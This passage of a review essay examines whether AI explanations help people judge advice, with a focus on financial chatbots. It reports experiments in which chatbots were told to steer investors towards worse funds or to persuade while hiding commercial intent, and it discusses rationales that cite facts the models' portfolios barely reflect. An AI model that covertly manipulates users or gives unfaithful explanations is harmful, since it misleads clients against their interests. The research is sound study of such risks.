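| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 points |

Without an explanation, people were almost as likely to switch to wrong advice as to right advice. Their high self-reliance reflected a general reluctance to change their minds. The explanation widened the gap between the two switching rates by about 7 points, but the reported test statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +19, so the experiment is compatible with either a useful improvement in judgement or none.

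Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave 302 people the same task with either highlighted words, reasons written by ChatGPT or no explanation. ChatGPT did not produce the verdicts and could have written reasons for the opposite verdict just as easily. Yet Haduong and Smith report that its reasons improved appropriate reliance, which is hard to reconcile with the verification argument. Perhaps the reasons drew readers' attention to features of the review that they could judge for themselves.

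Raising the stakes did not help here, although it had in the mazes. When participants stood to lose 80 cents for each wrong answer, relative self-reliance fell by 6% among people with no explanation and by 8% among those with written reasons, but neither change was statistically reliable. Still, the contrast with the mazes makes sense, because having more money at stake can encourage people to check only if they have a way to do so.

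### Trust and responsibility

In the most recent of these experiments, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026, *Unveiling the hidden layer*) asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The AI was 98% accurate on ordinary data, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until half of its recommendations were wrong. About half of the participants also saw a feature-based explanation.

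Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the ways in which this impression might affect harmful switching, meaning that someone abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In standardised units, their estimates were:

| Route from perceived transparency to harmful switching | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
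| Through giving the AI more responsibility for the outcome | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switching. Overall, people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches. An explanation may plausibly help someone scrutinise advice while also making her feel less need to do so, which would explain why so many experiments find little net effect.

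The evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers randomised the explanations, but not how transparent, competent or responsible the AI seemed. Participants rated all three after making their decisions, so someone who had followed the AI several times may have rated it more highly to justify doing so. The randomised comparison, between people with and without explanations, gives a much less clear result. The published correlations imply that people with explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches over the twelve cars, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to +0.7. The number of helpful switches barely differed.

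Across both groups, participants averaged 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones. On balance they would have done better to keep their first answers.

### The pooled evidence

The newest meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combines many such experiments. People did better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but the pooled gain from adding explanations to AI advice was small. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still.

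Haag pooled results on how well people performed, which differs from how appropriately they relied on the advice. A small pooled gain could therefore mean that explanations have little effect on people, or that they help and harm about equally, as they did with the beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study.

The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies. We would expect this from Fok and Weld's argument, because the same type of explanation can help with one task and mislead in another. Highlighted text, for example, can help someone confirm the answer to a trivia question but mislead a reader of film reviews. A more informative analysis would compare explanations that let people verify the answer with those that do not.

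### Making people think first

If people accept advice because checking it takes effort, a designer can make it harder to accept advice without thinking, instead of making checking easier. The service might ask for the user's own answer before it shows the advice, make the user wait briefly, or present the evidence for several options without recommending any. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions.

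Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos published the best-known test in 2021. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs in that test made people less likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Fok and Weld add that such designs take more time and mental effort. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers made people less inclined to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but few of them found those explanations useful.

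When most of the advice is good, a general reluctance to follow it helps users only if the rare bad recommendation harms them far more than a good one benefits them.

Matschak and colleagues recommend several safeguards they did not test, including having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. But participants in both their study and Schemmer and colleagues' study had already answered before seeing the AI's answer, and many still switched to wrong advice. Committing to a view first may protect people who have good grounds for it. An investor who has never bought a fund might only be committing to a guess, and that commitment could make her resist better advice.

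The extra time is at least easy to justify for customers who rarely make the decision. Someone who chooses a pension portfolio once in ten years can spare two minutes, whereas a lender's employee who handles fifty applications a day would resent a two-minute pause on each. But a firm may not want to ask customers for that time if it loses the impatient ones.

### What an investor can check

Financial explanations mix claims that a client can test in seconds with claims that nobody can test in time to be useful.

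| Claim | What she can compare it with | What she still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| "You plan to invest for 30 years." | Her own plans | Whether the service gave this the right weight |
| "The fund charges 1.2% a year." | The fund's published charges | Whether a similar fund costs less |
| "On £20,000, that is £240 in the first year." | A calculator | Whether the service is worth £240 |
| "The fund has returned 8% a year since 2016." | Published records | What it will return next |
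| "We expect it to return 7% a year." | Almost nothing | Whether the forecast is any good |
| "This portfolio suits a balanced investor." | Her own plans and nerves, in extreme cases | Whether a slightly different mix would suit her better |

Small numbers that a user can check, such as annual fees, can make a large difference to returns. If £10,000 grows at 5% a year before charges, it becomes about £25,500 after 20 years with a 0.2% annual fee and about £21,100 with a 1.2% annual fee.

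The expected return matters just as much, but experience reveals it very slowly. Suppose that an adviser promises an average of 7% a year when the true average is 5%, and that returns vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To tell the two averages apart at the usual 95% level, the client would need about

$$\left(\frac{1.96\times 15}{2}\right)^2 \approx 216 \text{ years}$$

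of returns. A list of the factors behind the forecast would not shorten the wait.

Suitability lies somewhere between the two, since a client can spot an extreme mismatch with her own plans but not a slight one.

Advice to buy the best fund raises a further problem because it implies a comparison with other funds. Fok and Weld illustrate this kind of problem with a variation on the maze, in which there are three exits and the AI claims to have found the one nearest the entrance. Drawing the path to that exit shows that the path exists, but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would benefit only if they saw the shortest paths to all three exits. By the same logic, users can learn little from a fund's fee without seeing its rivals' fees, and a firm that chooses which rivals to show can make an expensive fund look cheap.

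### Three explanations of one recommendation

Suppose a 34-year-old woman has £20,000 that she will need in three years for a house deposit, but a robo-advisor has recorded her investment horizon as 30 years. It recommends a fund that tracks a world share index and charges 1.2% a year, although another fund tracks the same index equally well for 0.2%. This advice contains two errors. Money she needs so soon probably shouldn't be in shares at all, and if she does want shares, she should buy the cheaper fund.

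The service could explain its recommendation in any of these ways:

- **Written rationale:** "This fund spreads your money across 1,500 companies, which gives it room to grow while limiting the damage if any one of them fails."
- **Feature-based explanation:** "Your 30-year horizon counted most in favour of this fund, followed by your steady income. Your modest savings counted slightly against it."
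- **Checkable comparison:** "You told us you will need this money in 30 years. The fund will cost you about £240 in the first year. The cheapest fund we found that tracks the same index would cost about £40."

Everything in the written rationale is true, and she could confirm the number of companies. But the same words would apply to the cheaper fund, and to an investor who actually had 30 years. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. Checking this rationale would not have helped her much, because neither error appears in it.

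Anyone who reads the first few words of the feature-based explanation can see that the horizon is wrong. The explanation doesn't help her check the fee, because the fee was not among the facts about her that the algorithm weighed. She also can't check whether her horizon should have counted for more than her income, but she doesn't need to, since the horizon is wrong.

The checkable comparison lets her see both errors without describing how the algorithm works. She needs only to remember her own plans and notice that £240 is more than £40. The comparison still depends on the service having searched honestly for the cheapest fund, which would take her longer to confirm.

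This exercise shows which errors a careful reader could find, but only an experiment could show how many real clients would find them. Finding that some parts of the advice are correct could also lead a reader to trust parts that can't be checked. If the service had recorded the client's horizon correctly and chosen the cheap fund, she might reasonably have come to trust it, and then accepted an inflated forecast of share returns that none of the three explanations would have helped her test.

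## When a chatbot argues for a financial product

A written rationale can be entirely true and still support the wrong fund. A chatbot can write one for almost any product in seconds and adapt it to the client's questions. It is hard to test whether people see through such arguments with ordinary portfolios, because nobody can say for certain which portfolio is wrong. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) solved this problem by having a chatbot promote one of two funds when one of them was a dominated option.

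### Two funds that track the same index

The researchers ran the experiment online in April and May 2026 and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 acted as investors and the rest as advisers or as a bank. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. She decided once how much of it, from 15 to 100 units, would go into an index fund every period, and the rest earned nothing. Only then did she see the exact fees of two funds that tracked the same index:

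- **Fund A** takes 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final balance.
- **Fund B** takes 6 units from each purchase and 3% of the final balance.

This looks like a trade-off, but it isn't one once the investor has fixed her amount. If she invests $x$ units per period, a fund with purchase fee $\beta$ and final fee $\alpha$ leaves her

$$(x-\beta)(1-\alpha)$$

of each contribution before market growth. Growth multiplies this amount by the same factor in both funds, so it cannot change which fund is better.

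| Invested per period | Fund A leaves | Fund B leaves | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 units | 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 | A |
| 100 units | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

The funds are equal after fees when $0.91(x-2)=0.97(x-6)$, which gives $x\approx 66.7$. Anyone who invests 66 units or less should choose A, and anyone who invests more should choose B, whatever their attitude to risk. With these fees, a shortcut is to convert the purchase fee to a percentage and add it to the final fee. At 45 units, A costs about 4.4% + 9% = 13.4% and B costs about 13.3% + 3% = 16.3%.

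The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small, fast OpenAI model. The researchers randomly chose which of two funds it should promote. Its prompt contained the name of that fund, the investor's amount and both funds' fees, but no arguments to use. The researchers instructed it to steer the investor subtly towards the chosen fund if she asked for a recommendation or seemed undecided, without revealing the assignment. It had to answer in no more than three short sentences and do no calculations unless she explicitly asked for a simple one.

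They also asked the model which fund was better for 1,000 randomly drawn amounts, without instructing it to promote a fund. It chose correctly 99% of the time, so the bad advice in the experiment came from the instruction, not from difficulty with the sums.

### How many people followed the advice?

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. With an adviser, the share depended heavily on which fund the adviser promoted:

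| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Human who reported working as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The customers of the German brokerage mostly ignored free advice, but these investors did not. One reason may be that the researchers required everyone with an adviser to send it at least one message. Investors most often sent just one, and few sent more than three, so a short exchange was enough to produce these effects.

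The results support the view that following more advice is good when the advice is good. Let $p$ be the share of investors to whom the neutrally presented chatbot promotes the better fund. The share who end up choosing that fund is then

$$87.2\,p + 34.4\,(1-p),$$

which exceeds 63.7% whenever $p$ is above about 0.55. A chatbot that was right 99% of the time and equally persuasive would bring the share to almost 87%. But the firm can lower $p$ with one line in the prompt, and the investor would have no easy way to notice.

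### Did good arguments work better than bad ones?

Without advice, about 36 in every 100 investors would have chosen the worse fund. Sound advice from the neutral chatbot corrected about 24 of them on balance, or 65%. Unsound advice misled about 29 of the roughly 64 who would have chosen the better fund, or 46%. This difference might suggest that people resisted bad arguments somewhat better than good ones.

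A closer look makes this less likely. Without advice, most people chose B whether or not it suited them. B won 88% of the investors for whom it was the better fund and 72% of those for whom it was the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suspect that people looked for the lower management fee, which resembles the annual charge that investors use to compare real index funds. Many correct choices were therefore probably the result of a habit that happened to fit. The clearest test is what happened when the chatbot argued against that habit, for A:

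| Investor's amount | Fund A is | Chose A without advice | Chose A when the neutral chatbot promoted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 units or less | Better | 28% | 74% |
| 67 units or more | Worse | 12% | 52% |

The chatbot multiplied the odds of choosing A by about 7.5 in both rows, so it persuaded people whom A would harm as effectively as people whom A would help. When the researchers presented the chatbot as the bank's, the figures in the right-hand column were 86% and 52%, so sound advice may have had some advantage. However, each of these percentages comes from only about 130 to 170 people, and the two groups of investors had chosen their own amounts.

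People who invested 67 units or more also tended to know more about finance. They did well on their own, but fewer than half of them chose the better fund after a chatbot promoted the worse one. Even so, among all investors whose chatbot promoted the worse fund, each additional correct answer on a four-question financial literacy test was associated with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of choosing the better one.

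The stakes were very low, which limits what we can conclude about real savings from the experiment. On average, investing one unit per period after fees produced about 11.1 units by the end. An investor who put 45 units per period into the wrong fund therefore lost about 14 units (less than 4 pence, at 400 units to the pound), and one who put in 100 lost about 22 (less than 6 pence). In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more, and few people would do arithmetic for 5 pence. But the losses were 3.3% and 2.2% of the final balance, which on a pension of £100,000 would be £3,300 and £2,200. Some savers would surely check more carefully for that much.

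### A disclosed interest and human rivals

When the researchers presented the chatbot as the bank's, they also told investors that another participant, acting as the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investors' choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make investors more sceptical and the chatbot less persuasive, but found no sign that it did. Among investors whose chatbot promoted the worse fund, those told of the bank's interest chose the better fund 0.8 percentage points more often. The 95% interval runs from about −7 to +9 points, so the disclosure could have kept at most about one in eleven of these investors from choosing the worse fund.

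This disclosure was vague, and other kinds might work better. It did not tell investors which fund would pay the bank, so even a suspicious investor had no reason to prefer one fund to the other. She could have disregarded everything the chatbot wrote, but she would still have had two fees that she found hard to compare.

The human advisers knew which fund would earn them a £2.50 commission, and their clients knew that a commission was involved. Lay advisers were less effective than the chatbots at promoting either the better fund or the worse one, so their advice helped fewer people and harmed fewer. The gap between promoting the better fund and promoting the worse one was 31 points for lay advisers and about 54 for the chatbots.

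Professional advisers came closer than amateurs to being as persuasive as the chatbots. When they promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of the investors they advised still chose the better one, compared with 34.8% across the two chatbot groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 200 investors had a professional adviser, so the comparison is rough. There is good evidence that chatbots are more persuasive than amateurs, but the experiment doesn't show whether they are more persuasive than professionals.

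### What the conversations contained

The researchers had GPT-5 mini sort the arguments in each conversation. Chatbots used the funds' fees as an argument in 90.8% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 80.5%. Although both funds tracked the same index, lay advisers appealed to returns or performance in 47 conversations, while chatbots did so in one of 1,200.

The chatbots' arguments were therefore usually relevant, but this did little to protect investors from bad advice. Each fund has one low fee, so an adviser can argue for either fund with a relevant and true statement, such as "A takes only 2 units when you buy" or "B takes only 3% at the end". To tell which fund is better, an investor has to compare them for her own amount, and the chatbot was prompted to leave such calculations out unless she asked. An explanation that included the figures 39.13 and 37.83 would have exposed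 the bad advice.

Differences in the kinds of argument did not explain why chatbots persuaded more people than humans did. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each adviser sounded on a scale from 1 to 9, regardless of whether the advice was right. Chatbots averaged 6.22 and humans 4.73. Investors were 6.6 percentage points more likely to choose the promoted fund for each extra point in their adviser's rating. When the researchers adjusted for this rating, the chatbots' lead in persuading investors fell from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, but it was 6.3 when they also adjusted for measures of tone and style.

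This is indirect evidence that chatbots won partly because they argued more convincingly. The model that rated the 2,000 conversations had also written the advice in 1,200 of them, and it may give higher ratings to text in its own style. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, gave similar results, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because language models may rate text similarly to one another but differently from people. "Argument quality" here also means only how convincing a text sounds. The rating was designed to ignore whether the advice is right, so it cannot show that better arguments lead to better choices.

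### Was it the reasons or the recommendation?

Every investor with a chatbot could get a recommendation, reasons for it and a conversation. No group received a recommendation alone. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of all three, and the reasons might account for most of it or hardly any.

In the transcripts, the recommendation seems to have mattered more than the argument about fees. Investors were 35 percentage points more likely to choose a fund when the adviser clearly recommended it. When the adviser cited fees, the difference was only 2 points, with a standard error of 6. However, advisers were not assigned to be clear or vague, and most conversations contained both a recommendation and a fee argument, so their effects are hard to separate. The Korean pension experiment did separate the recommendation from its rationale, and the recommended numbers alone had most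 of the influence they had when a rationale came with them.

Research outside finance adds to the concern that a chatbot's reasons can themselves mislead people. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Danry and colleagues in which adversarial explanations could persuade people more than accurate explanations or none at all. It also reports that trying to keep a model's answers short can make them less persuasive. If that holds for financial advice, the three-sentence limit may have made the chatbot less persuasive, and a version without the limit would have misled more people.

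A better test would combine features that studies have so far used separately. In the financial task of *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), participants record how they would divide their money between a stable fund and a risky one before a model argues for either. Their recorded choices show who changed their mind, which Greubel and colleagues could only infer by comparing groups. But neither fund is a dominated option, so a change of mind is not clearly a mistake. An experiment with a dominated fund, a recorded first choice and a group that saw only the recommendation could show how many people the reasons helped to correct a mistake and how many they misled.

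### Can people tell which chatbot advises them well?

People might still be protected if they noticed bad advisers and stopped using them. Investors in the two-fund experiment were slightly less satisfied with bad advice. They rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms could treat unusually low ratings as a reason to audit a chatbot. Any single client would find it hard to spot a gap this small, and some of the gap may come from people who had already rejected the advice.

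Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) looked at this more directly in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*. Sixty people each tried two versions of a chatbot built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with modest abilities even for late 2024, when the study ran. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. The chatbot interviewed participants about their preferences and then discussed four shares with them, one at a time. Participants then ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in them, and the researchers compared these rankings with a financial expert's.

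The measure was Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 on average when they are unrelated. If two rankings of four shares match, swapping two adjacent shares in one of them lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

| Chatbot | Average correlation with the expert's ranking |
|---|---|
| Did not use the interview | 0.11 |
| Used the interview | 0.31 |
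| Used the interview, extroverted style | 0.12 |
| Used the interview, conscientious style | 0.26 |

Half of the participants compared the top two versions, and the other half compared the bottom two. People in the first comparison agreed about equally with the statement "The advisor understands my needs" for both versions (averages of 5.76 and 5.72 out of 7), although one version did not use what they had told it. They noticed that the personalised version provided more of the financial knowledge they needed, but they did not trust it significantly more.

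In the other comparison, participants were more willing to use the extroverted chatbot again (5.46 versus 4.89). They also felt more comfortable relying on it, but that difference was significant only among people whose preferences both versions had recorded reasonably well. The extroverted version used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones. After reading the conversations, Takayanagi and colleagues concluded that it emphasized each share's attractions and left out serious drawbacks.

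The evidence that the cheerful adviser gave worse advice is weaker than the evidence that people liked it more. The correlation between two random rankings of four shares has a standard deviation of about 0.58. With about 30 people per version, the difference between correlations of 0.12 and 0.26 has a standard error of roughly 0.15, so chance could easily have produced it. It is safer to conclude that people liked the cheerful adviser more but didn't get better results from it.

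The study's most alarming figure is the average correlation of −0.23 for the ordinary personalised chatbot when the interview had failed to capture a participant's preferences, compared with 0.48 when it had succeeded. Takayanagi and colleagues take this to mean that a misinformed chatbot actively steers people towards the wrong shares. That may be true, but some interviews failed because participants confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock", and people who misunderstood their character would have ranked the shares badly with any adviser.

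### What people say they look for

If people often cannot recognise better advice, it helps to know what they judge it by. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults advice on decisions such as paying off credit card debt and building emergency savings. For each decision, an AI system wrote a neutral, analytical version of the advice. The researchers then rewrote it in the measured voice of a financial planner and in the chatty voice of an online forum, keeping the recommendation the same. They varied the source label separately, so some people saw the correct source, some a false one and some none.

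When participants saw all three styles side by side, 47.4% preferred the planner's style, 29.1% the forum's and 23.5% the AI's. The order was the same among people who saw no label. The planner's style also made the source seem more knowledgeable than the AI's style did, even though no planner wrote any of the text. An "expert" label had a similar effect, and the effects of style and label appeared to add to each other.

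When asked what guided their ranking, 65.6% of participants chose clear reasoning, 60.0% chose ease of reading and 50.9% chose the acknowledgement of risks. Only 7.0% said that the displayed source influenced them. About a third of participants saw no source, so the share among the others could have been as high as 10%. These answers fit the ratings, in which style affected more of people's judgements than labels did, although people do not always know what sways them.

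People liked the AI's style least, but participants in the two-fund experiment followed chatbots more often than lay advisers. Both findings can be true because the "AI style" was only one way a chatbot can write. The chatbot that promoted funds had instructions to be simple, friendly and natural. A firm could just as easily tell its chatbot to sound like a financial planner, so preferring how professionals sound doesn't protect people from software that can imitate them.

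Clear reasoning would be a useful sign of good advice if bad advice usually came with muddled reasons. Kapadia and colleagues could not test this, because they kept the recommendation the same across styles, never showed deliberately wrong advice and measured only whether people felt comfortable following the advice. In the two-fund experiment, a chatbot gave a clear reason for whichever fund its instructions named.

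### Reasons that name facts the portfolio hardly reflects

A chatbot's rationale can give a false impression even when no one has instructed the chatbot to mislead. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients and to explain how each client's profile had driven the choice. The profiles varied age, income, savings, debts, investment horizon, stated risk tolerance and other facts almost independently, so the researchers could see which facts changed the portfolios. For each type of investment, they fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the recommended share from the client's profile, then measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions.

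The table shows how much of that predictive weight belonged to the client's stated risk tolerance:

| Model | Shares | Bonds | Cash and savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | Under 30% |

GPT-4o's advice on how much a client should hold in shares depended almost entirely on her answer to one question. The newer models weighed her circumstances more evenly, and her liquid assets had the most influence on how much cash GPT-5.4 recommended. The finding that models largely ignore a client's other circumstances therefore applies much more to GPT-4o than to the newer models.

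Risk tolerance should matter a great deal, and Ross and Lo mention other researchers who consider this pattern broadly appropriate. Ross and Lo respond that suitable advice depends on a client's capacity to bear losses as well as her willingness. For example, a client may call herself an aggressive investor but have large debts and need the money in two years. A portfolio based only on her description would be unsuitable because she can't afford the losses she is willing to risk.

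A rationale could easily hide this problem. "Given your debts and your short horizon, we have balanced growth with stability" would reassure such a client that the portfolio was based on both facts. But the model can mention a fact from its prompt even if that fact did not change the portfolio.

One comparison suggests that a chatbot's explanations can become more personal while its portfolios become less so. Ross and Lo also ran the models in a version where they had to search the web before answering. Two AI judges compared GPT-5.4's rationales for 100 clients with and without the search. They judged that the reasoning fitted the individual client better with search in 37% of comparisons and better without it in about 3%, with the rest tied. Across the GPT-5.4 models, they noted that the rationales written with search engaged more explicitly with clients' debts, need for cash and tax position.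 Yet with search, GPT-5.4's portfolios became more alike from one client to the next, and the weight of risk tolerance in its choice of shares fell only slightly, from 55% to 51%.

This still does not prove that any particular rationale was unfaithful. The researchers did not check whether the facts named in each rationale had affected that client's portfolio, and different things may impress AI judges and clients. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* reports a related problem in experiments with several models, where irrelevant cues changed the models' investment recommendations even though the probabilities they stated stayed close to the correct ones. A reader who checked only those probabilities would have found little wrong, because the error arose when the models turned them into a recommendation.

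An explanation that states the client's circumstances can help her catch a wrong input, such as an incorrect investment horizon. But it is poor evidence that the model gave her horizon the right weight, or used it at all.

She can test that by changing one fact and asking again. Suppose a chatbot recommends 70% in shares and cites her £40,000 of debt as a reason for caution. If she removes the debt from her description, asks several times, and still gets about 70% each time, the debt made no real difference to the portfolio, even though the chatbot cited it.

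## Does information about the adviser work better than its reasons?

A client who cannot tell whether a chatbot's reasons are sound can still ask who earns money if she follows its advice, how well its past recommendations turned out, whether anyone has checked the software, and whether a person is responsible for its advice. Rules for human advisers have focused on the first of these questions, usually by requiring advisers to disclose conflicts of interest. Behavioural economists have found that such disclosure can leave the client worse off.

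### Disclosure can make the advice worse

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effect of disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest. They had 147 students act as either advisers or estimators of the value of jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed its value. Estimators in all three groups earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told estimators this in only one.

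Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount above the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
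| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount the suggestion may inflate it further to compensate, which they call strategic exaggeration. An adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which they call moral licensing.

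Estimators discounted the advice more after the warning, but not enough. With disclosure, the average suggestion rose by $4.00 and the average guess by $1.33, so estimators cancelled about two thirds of the extra exaggeration. Their average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right only because people tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice happened to offset this. Individual guesses were less accurate than when the conflict was hidden. Estimators also earned less, though the difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.052).

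A second experiment, with 261 people, removed the lucky offset by using house prices, which people could judge better. The four houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested $236,000 when their conflict of interest was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it.

The dissertation also describes an experiment that tested how disclosure affects the listener when there is no live adviser to respond to it. In it, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low. Answers shifted strongly towards the suggested figures, and the warnings made no significant difference.

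A chatbot feels no guilt that a warning could relieve, so moral licensing should not affect it directly, although it could affect the people who write its instructions. Strategic exaggeration could easily occur with chatbots too. If customers start to give less weight to a chatbot's recommendations, a firm that tries several sales prompts and keeps the most profitable one may end up with a pushier chatbot without anyone deciding to exaggerate.

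### Disclosure can make refusal harder

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), found a different problem, in how the client reacts. Their first experiment used 120 pairs of strangers at a research truck in Pittsburgh. In each pair, one person recommended one of two die-roll lotteries, and the other then chose between them. Lottery A was clearly better. In a pilot, 98% of people preferred it, and they valued it at about $30 on average, compared with $11 for B. Choosers saw every prize, so they could check the advice themselves.

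When advisers had nothing to gain, 93% of choosers took die A. Other advisers won a prize only if the chooser took die B, the worse lottery, and most of them recommended it. Some of these advisers had to disclose their interest in writing, including the words "I get nothing if you choose die A". The table shows how often people took the worse lottery in this experiment and three later ones.

| Experiment | Conflict hidden | Adviser disclosed it |
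|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 42% | 76% |
| Larger prizes | 30% | 75% |
| Choice made after the adviser had left | 12% | 42% |
| One prize known only to the adviser | 55% | 82% |

People trusted the advice less after the disclosure, as its supporters would hope. Among choosers in the first experiment whose adviser recommended B, agreement that the adviser had put their interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. But they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. The disclosure is meant as a warning, but it also works as a request for a favour, and the adviser is present when the person responds.

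They tested this explanation by changing how choosers learned about the conflict. 77% took B when the adviser disclosed it, 60% when the researchers disclosed it in a note that the adviser knew about, and 43% when the adviser did not know about the note. The adviser stood to gain the same amount each time, so sympathy for the adviser's finances cannot explain the differences. In another experiment, 71% chose B in front of an adviser who had disclosed the conflict, but only 41% stayed with B after the adviser left and they could change their minds.

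A client might also comply because refusing would look like an accusation of dishonesty. This pressure was probably small here, since the advice was so openly self-serving that a refusal would have revealed little new. It may matter more with a doctor or a family banker, whom people expect to put the client first.

### Does a machine create the same pressure?

Both pressures depend on someone whose feelings or income the client wants to protect. A robo-advisor doesn't watch the client decide or lose a prize when she refuses its advice. Sah and colleagues' closest condition to using a robo-advisor was the one in which people chose after the adviser had left. Disclosure still raised compliance by 30 percentage points in that condition. But those people had just met their adviser, who would learn their choice a few days later by receiving a $5 voucher or not, and few clients are likely to feel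 the same way about a bank's revenue.

The two-fund experiment supports this. Disclosing the bank's interest barely changed the share of investors who bought the worse fund, and the confidence interval rules out a rise of ten percentage points or more.

Disclosure can still backfire without a face-to-face meeting. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that a blogger's disclosure led readers to infer greater expertise, which made the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant. In finance, someone who reads that a service receives payments from a fund manager might conclude that it knows the manager's funds well. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) distinguishes this effect from social pressure, because the expertise cue raises trust, while social pressure leads people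 to follow advice even though they trust it less. For written advice from a machine, the expertise cue seems the more likely of the two.

### What does a "Sponsored" label do?

A chatbot that is paid to recommend products can label them as sponsored. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each picked a book to receive. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the catalogue "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page that ranked those books higher, while others asked a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

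| How the service promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Higher in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

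The right-hand column gives the average score across everyone. A person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias.

The placement of the books hardly mattered, but active persuasion had a large effect. Labels and a warning reduced this effect by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors give a 95% interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. Persuasion had added 34 points to the effect of neutral placement, so the labels and warning might have removed as much as a third of its influence, or none, but they did not restore the choices people made without a sales pitch.

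These labels were more specific than the bank's disclosure in the two-fund experiment because they showed exactly which products the chatbot was promoting. Yet many people seem not to have connected the labels with the chatbot's enthusiastic language. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. When the researchers then revealed the sponsorship and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by 5 percentage points even in the group that had already seen the labels.

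The experiment did not measure whether labels help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book was as likely as any other to suit the reader, and choosing one was not necessarily a mistake. A fund that pays its sellers more is often different, because buyers probably cover those payments through higher fees.

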